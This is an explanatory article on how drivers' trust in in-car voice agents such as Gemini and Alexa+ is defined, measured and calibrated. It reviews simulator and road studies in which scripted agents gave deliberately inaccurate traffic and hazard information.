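# Driver trust in voice agents: how it is calibrated and how it relates to driving performance

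## What does it mean to trust a voice agent in a car?

A voice agent is software in a car, or connected to one, that speaks to the driver and usually listens too. Drivers use voice agents to find their way, send messages, play music and ask questions, and some cars use them to announce what an automated driving system is about to do. Researchers who study driver trust examine how much drivers believe an agent will help them, how that belief affects what they do, and whether it matches how well the agent performs. Most of the ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field began studying trust decades ago to explain why pilots and plant operators sometimes rely too much on automation and sometimes refuse to use it.

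Trusting a voice agent too much or too little can make driving less safe. A driver who believes a wrong speed limit may drive too fast past a school, and one who has stopped listening may ignore a correct warning about a queue around the bend.

### Kinds of voice agent

The simplest agents play fixed announcements, such as a navigation system's instruction to take the next exit. The maker wrote the phrase in advance, and the car's position determines when it plays. Command-based assistants also respond to speech. For example, Tesla's *Voice Commands* lists a phrase that drivers can say to see the owner's manual. These assistants match speech to a set of functions, and they can fail when the driver words a request differently. Both types are scripted agents, because people wrote their utterances beforehand.

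A generative agent can hold a conversation of many turns, composing its replies with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) gives the example of a driver on the way to Lake Tahoe who asks Google's agent, Gemini, for some local history, then interrupts to hear more about Mark Twain's connection with the place. The agent composes its answer on the spot, so nobody checks it before the driver hears it.

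Some agents also carry out tasks with several steps. *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* (Kim, 2026) announced that drivers would be able to order dinner through Gemini later that year. For example, a driver could ask for double their usual order of fish tacos from the delivery service DoorDash and confirm with a tap. Gemini has to identify the usual order, change the quantity and submit it, so a mistake in the first step carries through to the end.

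By late 2026, generative agents are common in new cars and in many older ones. According to Kim, more than 250 million cars work with Android Auto, which puts a phone's apps on the car's screen, and Gemini was widely available there in May. Google's built-in car software runs in more than 100 models from 16 brands. In April, Google began replacing its older Google Assistant with Gemini in those cars, starting with English in the United States. GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in* reports that about four million General Motors vehicles in the United States qualify for the change. BMW's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* (2026) announced an assistant based on Amazon's Alexa+ for the iX3, with Germany and the United States as the first markets. Hall's *Apple CarPlay finally gets Gemini in a long-awaited update* (2026) reported that Gemini reached CarPlay in November.

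These products both hold conversations and control functions of the car. Gemini, for example, can talk about Mark Twain and will also turn on the heat and the defroster when the driver complains that the car is foggy and freezing.

### Trust, reliance and liking

Most of this research uses the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because trust depends on vulnerability, it matters when a driver with little charge left in the battery asks whether a mountain pass is open, but hardly at all when a driver asks for a song, which risks almost nothing.

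Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent says or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect the two through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose an agent has found the right exit every day for a month. The driver believes it is accurate, comes to trust it, intends to follow its directions today, and then follows them.

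Trusting a system does not always lead a person to use it. They may have no time to switch it on, or may find it more trouble than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. A driver who knows the road may trust the agent completely and ignore it, while a driver who is lost in a strange city may follow an agent without trusting it much because there is no better option. This is why Lee and See resist definitions that treat trust as a willingness to act or as the act itself. Under those definitions, a researcher who sees a driver follow an instruction would count it as trust, whatever the driver's reason was.

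Compliance is the kind of reliance in which the driver follows a particular instruction or warning. Research on warnings sometimes treats the two as separate. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, follow Joachim Meyer in using "compliance" for a driver's willingness to respond to a warning and "reliance" for the willingness to depend on the system to point out threats. A driver who brakes at a spoken warning is complying, while one who stops checking the road ahead because the agent has been silent is relying on it in Meyer's narrower sense. Either can change without the other, since false alarms give a driver reason to doubt warnings and missed hazards give a driver reason to doubt silence.

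Researchers do not always distinguish trust from compliance. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, counted how often drivers in a simulator obeyed a spoken request to take back control from the car, and called the count "behavioral trust". In the terms above, they measured compliance. A driver might obey out of trust, but also out of caution or to do what the experimenter seems to want.

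Liking an agent is also different from trusting it, since someone can enjoy its jokes and still double-check every direction it gives. Taylor and colleagues measured likability and trust with separate questionnaires. Acceptance is the willingness to have and use the system, and it can change for reasons unrelated to performance. Lee and See cite research in which dominant people more readily accepted software with assertive wording ("You should definitely do this"), and submissive people more readily accepted software with tentative wording ("Perhaps"). People's preferences can even contradict their behaviour. In other work that Lee and See review, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

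### Calibration, task by task

Calibration is how closely a driver's trust in an agent matches the agent's reliability at a given task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, which leads people to use the system where it will fail them. Trust that falls short of the system's capability is distrust, which leads people to give up help they could have had. Their examples come from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

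*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust in automated driving as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. This definition sets a clear target but is awkward to measure, because people report trust in points on a questionnaire, engineers report reliability as a percentage, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. An experimenter can more easily check whether trust rises and falls with reliability. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely trust follows these changes. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust.

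Another property of trust is functional specificity, the degree to which a person trusts each of a system's functions separately. It matters a great deal for voice agents. Suppose an agent plays the right song 98 times in 100 and gives the right speed limit 70 times in 100. A driver who asks for both equally often, and expects either to be right 84 times in 100, is correct about the agent's average accuracy but wrong about both tasks. The driver undertrusts the agent by 14 points on music, which does no harm, and overtrusts it by 14 points on speed limits, which may lead to a fine or a crash. If a study measured only overall trust in "the assistant", this driver's trust would look perfectly calibrated.

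Stamatiou and Karakonstantis point out in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that voice assistants use one simple interface, speech in and speech out, for many functions that differ in reliability, so users struggle to say exactly what they are relying on the assistant to do. The parts behind the voice can also fail separately. For example, speech recognition may falter in a noisy cabin while everything else works. Assistants also typically give answers as flat statements, with no sign of how likely they are to be true, so the driver hears the same assured voice whether the request is for a song or the speed limit.

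An agent's reliability also changes over time. An agent that recognises speech accurately in a parked car may make mistakes on the motorway with a window open, and a well-calibrated driver would trust it less there.

Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car*, a help page for Android Auto, warns that Gemini "can hallucinate [make things up] and present inaccurate information as factual" and tells drivers not to rely on it for critical or safety-related matters while they drive. The advice is sound, but drivers may find it hard to tell which matters are safety-related. For cars with Google's software built in, Kim advertises Gemini as a way to identify a mysterious indicator light on the dashboard, and some of those lights concern the brakes.

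### What the agent says, what it does, and what it speaks for

Trust in a voice agent is hard to define, partly because tasks differ and partly because drivers can be referring to different things. Drivers who say that they trust "the car's assistant" may mean that they trust what it says, the actions it carries out, or the automated driving system whose decisions it announces.

How much the last of these matters depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE International sorts cars into six levels of automation. At Level 0 the person drives, though the car may give warnings or step in briefly. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car drives and watches the road in set conditions, and the driver must take over when it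 issues a takeover request, for instance because visibility has dropped. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to fall back on within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

On an evening trip, a driver in a Level 3 car with a generative agent might ask for a pharmacy that is still open. The agent could answer correctly, naming an open pharmacy and its closing time, but then act wrongly by setting the navigation to another branch of the same chain that closed an hour ago.

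Later, on the motorway, the car is driving itself and correctly brakes for a broken-down lorry, but the agent wrongly explains that there are roadworks ahead. A driver who judges the driving by the explanation will now think less of the automated system, even though it responded correctly. Ten minutes later, the agent gives a fluent and accurate forecast of rain. When the rain arrives, the cameras can no longer detect the lane markings, and the car drifts before it alerts the driver to take over. A driver who took the good forecast as a sign of good driving will have overestimated the system, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

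The software that talks to a driver is often separate from the software that drives the car. In December 2025, Tesla released a test version of a feature that let drivers set and change destinations by talking to Grok, a generative agent. According to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025), the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system could then drive there. Even if Grok is excellent at understanding where someone wants to go, that is no evidence of how the car will handle a junction on the way.

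In a simulator, Taylor and colleagues had small humanoid robots speak for a Level 3 car and varied the accuracy of what the robots said separately from how the car drove. The robots gave 15 of the 30 drivers only correct information. For the other 15, one piece of information in three was false. But the trust questionnaire covered the agent and the automation as a single system, so a low score could mean doubt about the robot's statements, the car's driving, or both.

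### Judgement and feeling

Trust also differs in its basis. Cognitive trust comes from judging that the agent is competent and dependable, while affective trust comes from a feeling of care, warmth or attachment. A curt navigation voice that has never missed a turn may earn a lot of cognitive trust but no affective trust. A cheerful agent that asks how the driver's job interview went may earn affective trust before it has given any directions.

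Lee and See divide the evidence for judging a system's competence into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does, such as whether it got the last ten exits right. *Process* is how it works, such as whether it reads speed limits from road signs or from an old map. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. Lees and Lee apply this scheme to collision alarms. An unnecessary alarm counts against the system's performance, but if the driver sees which parked car set it off, the alarm is understandable and shows how the system works, which a random alarm does not.

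In Lee and See's model, trust is ultimately an emotional response, and feelings influence analysis more strongly than analysis influences feelings. Lee and See do not treat this as a defect. They cite patients with damage to one region of the prefrontal cortex who could still reason but made poor decisions, apparently because they lacked the emotional signals that steer other people away from bad outcomes. A driver's unease after an odd instruction may be a useful signal of the same kind.

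A voice can mislead drivers because it constantly supplies cues that affect their feelings, whether or not those cues carry any information about the task. People judge one another's trustworthiness partly by how they talk, and a designer can give a calm, friendly way of talking to an agent with poor map data as easily as to one with good data. People also base trust on categories, so they may trust an agent that speaks like an experienced professional as much as a real one would deserve. Lee and See warn that people who pick the wrong category will form distorted expectations of what the machine can do.

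Affective trust is close to liking, but a driver who has it also feels that the agent will look out for them.

### Is "trust" the right word?

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue that people can rely on a voice assistant but cannot properly trust it. They build on two accounts of trust between people. Richard Holton holds that to trust someone is to treat them as a person who can deserve praise or blame, and to be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. Katherine Hawley holds that it is to expect them to meet a commitment. A navigation system makes no commitments and cannot betray anyone, so its failures are only malfunctions.

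Stamatiou and Karakonstantis illustrate the point with an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps took them through a dangerous area in South Africa, where attackers injured and robbed them. The app planned a route, as it was meant to, but the couple had also expected it to keep them safe. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis suggest they expected this partly because such apps do many things, talk to people and sound confident.

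Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, and that trust between people is reciprocal while a machine does not care what its user thinks of it. They argue that people nonetheless hold an attitude towards machines that affects whether they rely on them, and that it "can be measured consistently". In one supporting experiment that they review, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though it was really the same controller. Their trust in their partner was more closely tied to the decision to hand over control when they thought the partner was a machine.

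Stamatiou and Karakonstantis ask whether trust in a machine is ever appropriate, while Lee and See ask whether people have an attitude that helps explain what they do. These are mostly different questions. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis's philosophical account is compatible with people having such an attitude, since they agree that users often treat voice assistants as social partners. Lee and See's psychological definition is therefore adequate for explaining how people drive, even if the attitude is called something other than trust.

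The objection still applies to the question of who owes the driver something. The company that sells an agent can make promises that the agent itself cannot, and drivers may hear one in how the company describes its product. For example, a Google help page introduces Gemini as "your driving co-pilot" and also tells drivers not to rely on it for safety-related matters.

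## How are trust and driving performance measured?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They ask drivers about it or infer it from what drivers do. Driving is easier to record, because a simulator or an instrumented car logs speed, steering and position many times a second. Researchers still have to decide which of those measurements show good driving, and whether any of them relate to trust.

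### Trust questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) proposed the questionnaire that researchers in this field use most. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are meant to express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". But one of these, "I am familiar with the system", may not indicate trust, because a driver could agree strongly with it after months of learning an agent's faults.

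Jian and colleagues built the scale from a long list of words, which seven students of English or linguistics helped to sort. A group of 120 people rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and another group compared 30 of those words in pairs. Jian and colleagues then wrote statements to represent the clusters of similar words. Some clusters were odd, such as one that grouped "love" and "friendship" with "reliability" and is represented by a single statement, "The system is reliable". Participants judged the words in relation to automated systems in general, not a machine they had used. Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal, and recommended checking whether people's scores and their reliance both fall as a system gets worse.

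Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. They also found that it skews answers towards positive ratings, so an average of 5 out of 7 for a voice agent may be partly due to this bias. Comparisons between two agents on the same scale are less affected, since the skew probably applies to both.

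Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is simply low trust. Those who want a single score reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12. Jian and colleagues supported this by finding that the more closely people linked a word with trust, the less they linked it with distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). Because people were rating words, this doesn't show whether a person can trust and distrust the same machine.

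Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot, one behaving well and the other badly. When the car behaved badly, it seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted much better, although one of the usual measures of fit still did not meet its threshold.

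A single score can hide a driver's mixed feelings. Suppose a driver gives 6 to all seven trust statements, because the agent navigates well, and 6 to all five distrust statements, because it seems to favour restaurants that pay to be recommended. Reversing the distrust ratings turns each 6 into a 2, so the single score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12, or about 4.3. A driver with no strong views who marks the midpoint throughout scores 4.0, almost the same.

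*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found that the statements fell into two groups, but noted that the negative wording of five of them might be the cause, and concluded that the scale was sound as an overall measure. Reporting a separate score for each group is safer, since readers can combine them later. The paper also shortened the scale to three statements, about whether people feel confident in an AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. In tests with 362 people, both the short form and the full scale distinguished better assistants from worse ones. The participants read scenarios and reported what they would intend to do, so the tests do not show that either version predicts what drivers do on the road. The short form also omits every distrust statement, so it cannot show when someone both trusts and distrusts an assistant.

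Researchers can replace "the system" with "the assistant" in a scale to make clear that they mean the voice. But Scharowski and colleagues warn that rewording may change what a scale measures, and that few researchers check whether it has.

The Jian scale does not separate cognitive from affective trust, so some researchers, including those who tested a ChatGPT-based agent in a driving simulator, use scales from McAllister (1995). *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* tested these scales on 194 managers and professionals to study trust between colleagues. The cognitive items cover matters such as a colleague's competence and track record. The affective items cover the bond between two people, such as whether both would feel a loss if one of them moved to another post. The cognitive items apply fairly well to a car, but the affective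 items assume that care is mutual, and a driver may be fond of an assistant without believing that it cares about them.

The affective scale is disputed even for measuring trust between colleagues. A 2023 review by Legood and colleagues advised against using it because it does not separate feeling from judgement well enough, according to Psych Safety's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, a web summary of McAllister's paper.

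*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) offers an alternative written for AI agents, which uses adjectives such as "caring" and "patient" for affective trust and "proficient" and "dependable" for cognitive trust. In one test, a manipulation meant to raise affective trust increased general trust by 1.68 points on the rating scale when cognitive trust was low, but made almost no difference when cognitive trust was high. Researchers who collected only an overall rating could see trust rise without knowing that the increase came from affective trust.

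### Asking during the drive and asking afterwards

Most questionnaires are too long to answer while driving, so drivers fill them in after they park. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) show in *How Can I Trust You?* that this can miss information about trust during the drive. Eight times in each 15-minute drive, they asked 40 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car over an intercom, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" Drivers answered on a scale from 1 to 7. In the last drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time.

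Half the drivers experienced the swerves early in the drive, and the other half experienced them late. In the early group, trust fell after the first swerve, had begun to recover ten seconds after the second one ended, and kept rising. A single rating at the end of the drive would have missed most of this. Immediately after the failure, trust had dropped by about 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, and the difference was not significant. But if the drivers had only answered a questionnaire at the end, the late group would have done so soon after the swerves and the early group after many minutes of good driving, so the results might have suggested that late failures do more damage. Ebinger and colleagues mention an earlier study that found this using a questionnaire after the task, and a possible explanation, which is that people tend to give most weight to what happened last.

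A rating given after the drive also can't show which event changed the driver's trust. A driver who rates their trust as 4 may have trusted the agent moderately throughout, or completely until it misread a speed limit.

Asking drivers about trust frequently has its own drawbacks. Ebinger and colleagues accept that a single question is imprecise and doesn't show why a driver gave a particular answer. In their review of methods, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found that researchers very often write their own single question for one study, which makes results hard to compare. They recommend taking the question from an established scale instead. In studies of voice agents, a spoken question also interrupts the conversation being studied.

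Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, used a less intrusive method, giving 13 people in a simulator a "distrust button" to press whenever they felt uneasy or lost confidence in the car. The button marks the moment precisely, but it records only losses of trust, and only those the driver notices and reports.

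Even when people rate their trust promptly and honestly, the rating can reflect their own success at the task as well as the machine's performance. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory test. In each round they picked the picture they had seen before, heard or saw a computer aid's recommendation, chose again and rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong. Similarly, two drivers who hear the same wrong direction may rate the agent differently if one reads the road sign in time and the other misses the exit.

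### What drivers do

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting drivers or depending on their memory. However, how much people rely on a machine does not always reflect how much they trust it. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare, while people facing a serious risk may rely on themselves instead.

The most direct measure of trust is how often drivers follow the agent's advice. This overstates the agent's influence when drivers would have done the same thing anyway, such as taking an exit they had already planned to take. Some researchers therefore ask people to choose first and count only the cases where the advice differs from their choice. The measure is also not very informative when nearly everyone complies. Taylor and colleagues told drivers that they could refuse requests to take over, but drivers refused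 only 9 of 240, so any difference in compliance between groups depends on those nine refusals.

Frequent checking suggests distrust, as when a driver looks at the map after every spoken direction. But checking takes time and effort, so drivers may check less in heavy traffic even if their trust in the agent hasn't increased. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people with too little to do may check a machine routinely.

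Researchers often measure trust in an automated car by recording how much the driver watches the road. Ebinger and colleagues gave drivers videos to watch and compared an easy drive with a risky one, in which it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went. From the easy drive to the risky one, average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8, the share of time spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%, and takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. The three measures changed together, which suggests they reflect trust. But the drifting also gave drivers evidence that the car was driving worse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of poorer performance. Drivers might also have watched the road more closely in heavy rain however much they trusted the car.

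Glances and trust ratings can also give different results. Li and colleagues had participants ride in a hesitant automated car that braked early and stopped for a long time. Trust on the Jian scale did not fall significantly compared with normal driving, but the average number of long, fixed looks rose from about 115 to 201. The increase might reflect doubt that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect, or it might have occurred because a slower car on the same route gives people more time to look at things. When people drive the car themselves, they have to look at the road, so those glances show little about their trust in the voice.

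Taking over from an automated car suggests distrust, but the decision also depends on how confident drivers are in their own skill. Kohn and colleagues add that people dislike switching back and forth, so drivers with mild doubts may not take over. Some drivers also take over because they enjoy driving.

Takeover speed is even harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues timed drivers from the end of the words "please take over" until they switched off the automation. Drivers took 1.54 seconds on average when the agent's information was always accurate and 2.45 seconds when a third of it was false. Taylor and colleagues think the second group paused to check the road. If so, a faster takeover reflects more trust in the agent. But other researchers whom Kohn and colleagues review expect people who trust automation to react slowly, because they have stopped paying attention. A fast takeover may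 therefore reflect either trust in the agent or distrust of the automation.

Ratings could help settle which, and Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting them alongside behavioural data. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, though, scores on the Jian trust scale did not differ significantly between the two groups. The questionnaire may have missed a real difference because each group had only 15 drivers, or the delay may have had little to do with trust.

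### Driving and attention

Lane deviation is how much a car's sideways position varies within its lane, and researchers usually calculate it as a standard deviation. Suppose five readings put a car 20 and 10 centimetres left of the lane's centre, on the centre, and 10 and 20 centimetres right of it. The average position is the centre, and the squared distances from it average 200, so the lane deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14 centimetres. A driver who stays exactly 30 centimetres left of centre has a lane deviation of zero, so the measure shows how steady the car's position is but not whether that position is safe.

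Researchers make the same calculation for acceleration, where a high figure means jerky driving, and for steering wheel angle. The meaning of all these measures depends on the driving situation. Taylor and colleagues analysed steering separately for roadworks, where the driver had to change lanes, and for events such as fog, where the driver did not. A large turn of the wheel is correct when the driver has to change lanes, but may be a sign of poor control otherwise.

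Researchers measure reactions to hazards by staging an event, such as a lorry braking ahead, and timing how long the driver takes to brake. They may also record the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A driver 30 metres behind the lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. Drivers start to expect hazards after the first one, so the first usually gives the best measure of how they react to a surprise.

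Collisions are the most important measure of driving performance but the hardest to use, because they are rare. If one agent leads to a crash in 5% of drives and another in 10%, and 20 people drive once with each, the chance of seeing no crashes is 36% with the first and 12% with the second. A small study could therefore record no crashes with either and miss a doubling of the risk. Taylor and colleagues could not have counted crashes, because their simulated car avoided the obstacle when the driver ignored a request, to spare participants distress.

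Cameras or eye-tracking glasses show where drivers look. Researchers need to record both how long each glance away from the road lasts and how long the eyes are off the road in total. Eight one-second glances and two four-second glances both total eight seconds, but at 100 km/h the car travels about 28 metres during each one-second glance and about 111 metres during each four-second glance.

A voice agent may occupy a driver's mind even if the driver rarely or never looks at it. *Multisensory Signal Detection*, by Merat and Jamson, describes earlier European experiments in which a demanding task with nothing to look at made drivers stare at the middle of the road and look less to the sides. Such a driver might score well on lane deviation and eyes off the road but fail to notice a cyclist approaching from a side street.

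Detection tasks measure how much attention drivers have to spare. Drivers press a switch each time they notice a signal, and slower or missed responses indicate that they have less spare attention. Merat and Jamson tested 24 drivers in a simulator, using a red circle on the screen, a burst of noise or a buzz on the neck as the signal. Signals came every two to five seconds. A press counted as a hit if it came between 0.2 and 2 seconds after the signal, and faster presses were treated as guesses.

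The drivers also either counted backwards aloud in sevens or typed phone numbers on a touchscreen. The average response to the red circle took 472 milliseconds with driving alone, 622 with counting and 827 with typing. Responses to the noise and the buzz slowed by about the same proportion. Since counting slowed reactions to a touch on the neck as much as to a light, Merat and Jamson concluded that the tasks compete for general attention and not just for the eyes. The typing result may overstate how much attention typing takes, because typing and pressing the switch both needed the hands.

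The Detection Response Task is a standardised version of this method, and researchers have used it on real roads with drivers talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational agent. It adds a task that isn't part of ordinary driving, and a delay in pressing a switch is not the same as a delay in braking. It is most useful for comparing activities, such as talking to an agent and talking to a passenger.

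### Simulators, real roads and the hidden operator

Most of these studies use simulators, which range from a desk with a steering wheel to a whole car on a moving platform. Researchers can present every driver with the same lorry at the same moment, and can have an agent give dangerous advice without hurting anyone. But trust depends on being exposed to loss, and people in a simulator know they won't be hurt. Ebinger and colleagues threatened drivers' pay to put something at stake, then paid everyone in full. Still, the possible loss of a few euros is much less serious than a crash at 130 km/h.

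Studies on real roads expose drivers to real danger and to the noise, glare and patchy phone signal that make agents fail. However, researchers cannot control the traffic, so they need more drivers to average out differences such as an empty road for one driver and a queue for another. They also cannot responsibly plant a false statement that might cause a crash, so road studies provide more evidence about attention than about how drivers handle serious errors.

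In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person does part of the machine's job. The driver talks to what seems to be a voice agent, but a person in another room or on the back seat listens and chooses each reply, which a synthetic voice reads out. In other versions, a concealed driver controls a car that seems to drive itself. Researchers can use this method to test an agent before it is built and to choose which of its statements will be false.

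A human operator playing the agent, however, understands mumbled and half-finished requests that speech recognition would miss, and may take longer to reply than software would. Operators also get tired and vary from one session to the next unless they follow strict rules. The results can show how drivers respond to an agent that makes a certain number of mistakes, but not how many a real product makes. The method also depends on deception, and drivers who suspect that a person is listening may trust the agent as they would trust a person.

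### Two measurements for calibration

None of the trust measures shows calibration on its own. If an agent's average trust rating rises from 4 to 5 after a software update, calibration has improved only if drivers trusted the agent too little before or the agent has become more reliable. Researchers therefore also have to measure the agent's reliability on the same task. They can set a scripted agent's reliability in advance, as Taylor and colleagues did. A generative agent may give each driver a different answer, so someone has to check the answers one by one.

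Having drivers rate their trust as a percentage puts it on the same scale as reliability. Kohn and colleagues describe one questionnaire on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a given way. They caution that beliefs about reliability are only one part of trust.

Researchers can also look at which statements drivers act on. For example, an agent might make 100 statements, of which 76 are right and 24 are wrong. A decision is appropriate if the driver follows a right statement or rejects a wrong one.

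| | Right statements followed (of 76) | Wrong statements followed (of 24) | Total followed | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 70 | 18 | 88 | 70 + 6 = 76 |
| Driver B | 64 | 6 | 70 | 64 + 18 = 82 |
| Someone who follows everything | 76 | 24 | 100 | 76 + 0 = 76 |

Driver A follows 92% of the agent's right statements and 75% of its wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. Driver B follows 84% of the right statements and 25% of the wrong ones, a gap of 59 points, so B relies on the agent less and is better calibrated. A thinks about each statement but does no better than someone who follows them all. Researchers who treated more reliance as better would have rated A above B.

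To do well, a driver has to know when the agent is likely to be wrong, not just how often. A driver who knew that the agent was right 76% of the time, and followed 76% of its statements at random, would follow about 58 right ones and reject about 6 wrong ones out of 100 statements. That makes 64 appropriate decisions, fewer than any of the others.

The count also treats all errors as equal, although some are more harmful than others. Driver A ignores 6 right statements and follows 18 wrong ones, while driver B ignores 12 and follows 6. If the statements are speed limits, and following a wrong one is five times as harmful as ignoring a right one, A's weighted errors total 6 + 18 × 5 = 96 and B's total 12 + 6 × 5 = 42. B has the lower total whenever following a wrong statement is more than half as harmful as ignoring a right one.

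If the statements are warnings of stopped traffic, ignoring a true one could lead to a crash, while slowing for a false one wastes a few seconds. We can reflect this by giving the first error 10 penalty points and the second 1. A's errors now total 6 × 10 + 18 = 78 points and B's total 12 × 10 + 6 = 126. A driver who slows down at every warning does best, with 24 points.

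## What happens when the agent gives wrong information?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set an agent's accuracy in advance and compared how people responded to higher and lower error rates. The main experiments were published between 1998 and 2008 and used scripted agents. They do not show how often current products make errors, or how drivers cope when a language model invents an answer.

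### Wrong traffic reports

In the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), Kantowitz and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 drivers who knew Seattle. The drivers watched video of real streets on one screen and chose each stretch of road from a map on another, without steering. Before entering a stretch, they had to ask about its traffic, and a synthetic voice read out the answer, which also appeared on the screen. Two trips crossed Seattle and two crossed an invented city with the same road layout, and each trip had seven stretches.

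On the first two trips, every report was correct. On the last two, half the drivers received two wrong reports out of seven (71% accuracy) and the other half received four (43% accuracy). All the errors were false statements about traffic. Some were harmful, because the agent reported light traffic on a congested road, and others were harmless, because it reported heavy traffic on a clear one.

Drivers began each trip with a $15 bonus. They lost up to $2.14 for each stretch that was not on the best route, and half of whatever remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. The first time could therefore cost them $7.50 and the second $3.75.

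Drivers lost more money when some of the reports were wrong. They also did worse in Seattle, which they knew, than in an invented city. Even with perfect reports, they lost an average of $10.34 in Seattle and $8.67 in the invented city, although they asked for about as many reports in each. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that drivers relied on their own ideas about Seattle's traffic and gave the reports less weight. Drivers also rated their confidence in themselves higher in Seattle, at 76.6 out of 100 compared with 71.7 in the invented city.

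After each stretch of driving, drivers rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100. Trust was lower when reports were wrong, and lower at 43% accuracy than at 71%. In the 43% group, it fell below the drivers' confidence in themselves. Kantowitz and colleagues took this to mean that people would rather use their own judgement. They concluded that information with 71% accuracy was still acceptable and useful, but advised designers to aim higher.

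However, nobody in the experiment drove without the system, so it cannot show that a system with 71% accuracy is better than having no system. The extra losses don't show that drivers made worse decisions either, because someone who sensibly follows a wrong report of light traffic into a queue still loses half the bonus. The accurate trips always came first, and drivers' losses fell slightly with practice, from $9.80 on the first trip to $9.20 on the second. If practice kept helping, the experiment understates the harm that the wrong reports did.

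### Wrong hazard warnings

In *Got Info?*, Jonsson, Harris and colleagues (2005) had 60 people aged 18 to 25 drive a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals for about 25 minutes. A third of them heard 33 recorded messages, such as the current speed limit or a hazard warning, each at the right moment. Another third heard the same recordings, but with some moved to other points in the drive so that 30% were inaccurate or inappropriate. The rest heard no messages.

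Moving a roadworks warning to the wrong stretch of road can cause two errors, because the driver hears a false statement there and later reaches the real roadworks with no warning. An agent made "70% accurate" this way could make about ten false statements and miss about ten events in 25 minutes. By contrast, the agent in the Seattle experiment could not miss anything, because drivers had to ask about every stretch.

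Drivers with the fully accurate agent had significantly fewer accidents than those with the 70% accurate agent or no agent. They also did better than both groups on an index of bad driving that combined accidents with speeding, traffic-light violations and crossing the centre line. In questionnaires after the drive, people rated the 70% accurate agent as less authoritative, qualified and trustworthy in character than the fully accurate one.

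Jonsson and colleagues report no significant overall difference between drivers with a 70% accurate agent and drivers with none, so their results don't establish their conclusion that even a 70% accurate agent can reduce accidents. Men had about as many accidents with this agent as without one. The conclusion therefore depends on the women in the study, and the evidence about them is weak, as discussed below.

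*How accurate must an in-car information system be?* (Jonsson, Harris and Nass, 2008) tested more levels of accuracy. In a simulator, 100 drivers drove for 25 minutes with either no agent or one that announced hazards and traffic events with 100%, 88%, 76% or 64% accuracy. As accuracy fell, people drove worse and trusted and liked the agent less. They also trusted and liked the car less, so an inaccurate agent may hurt the carmaker's reputation. The agent helped women in particular, as in the 2005 study.

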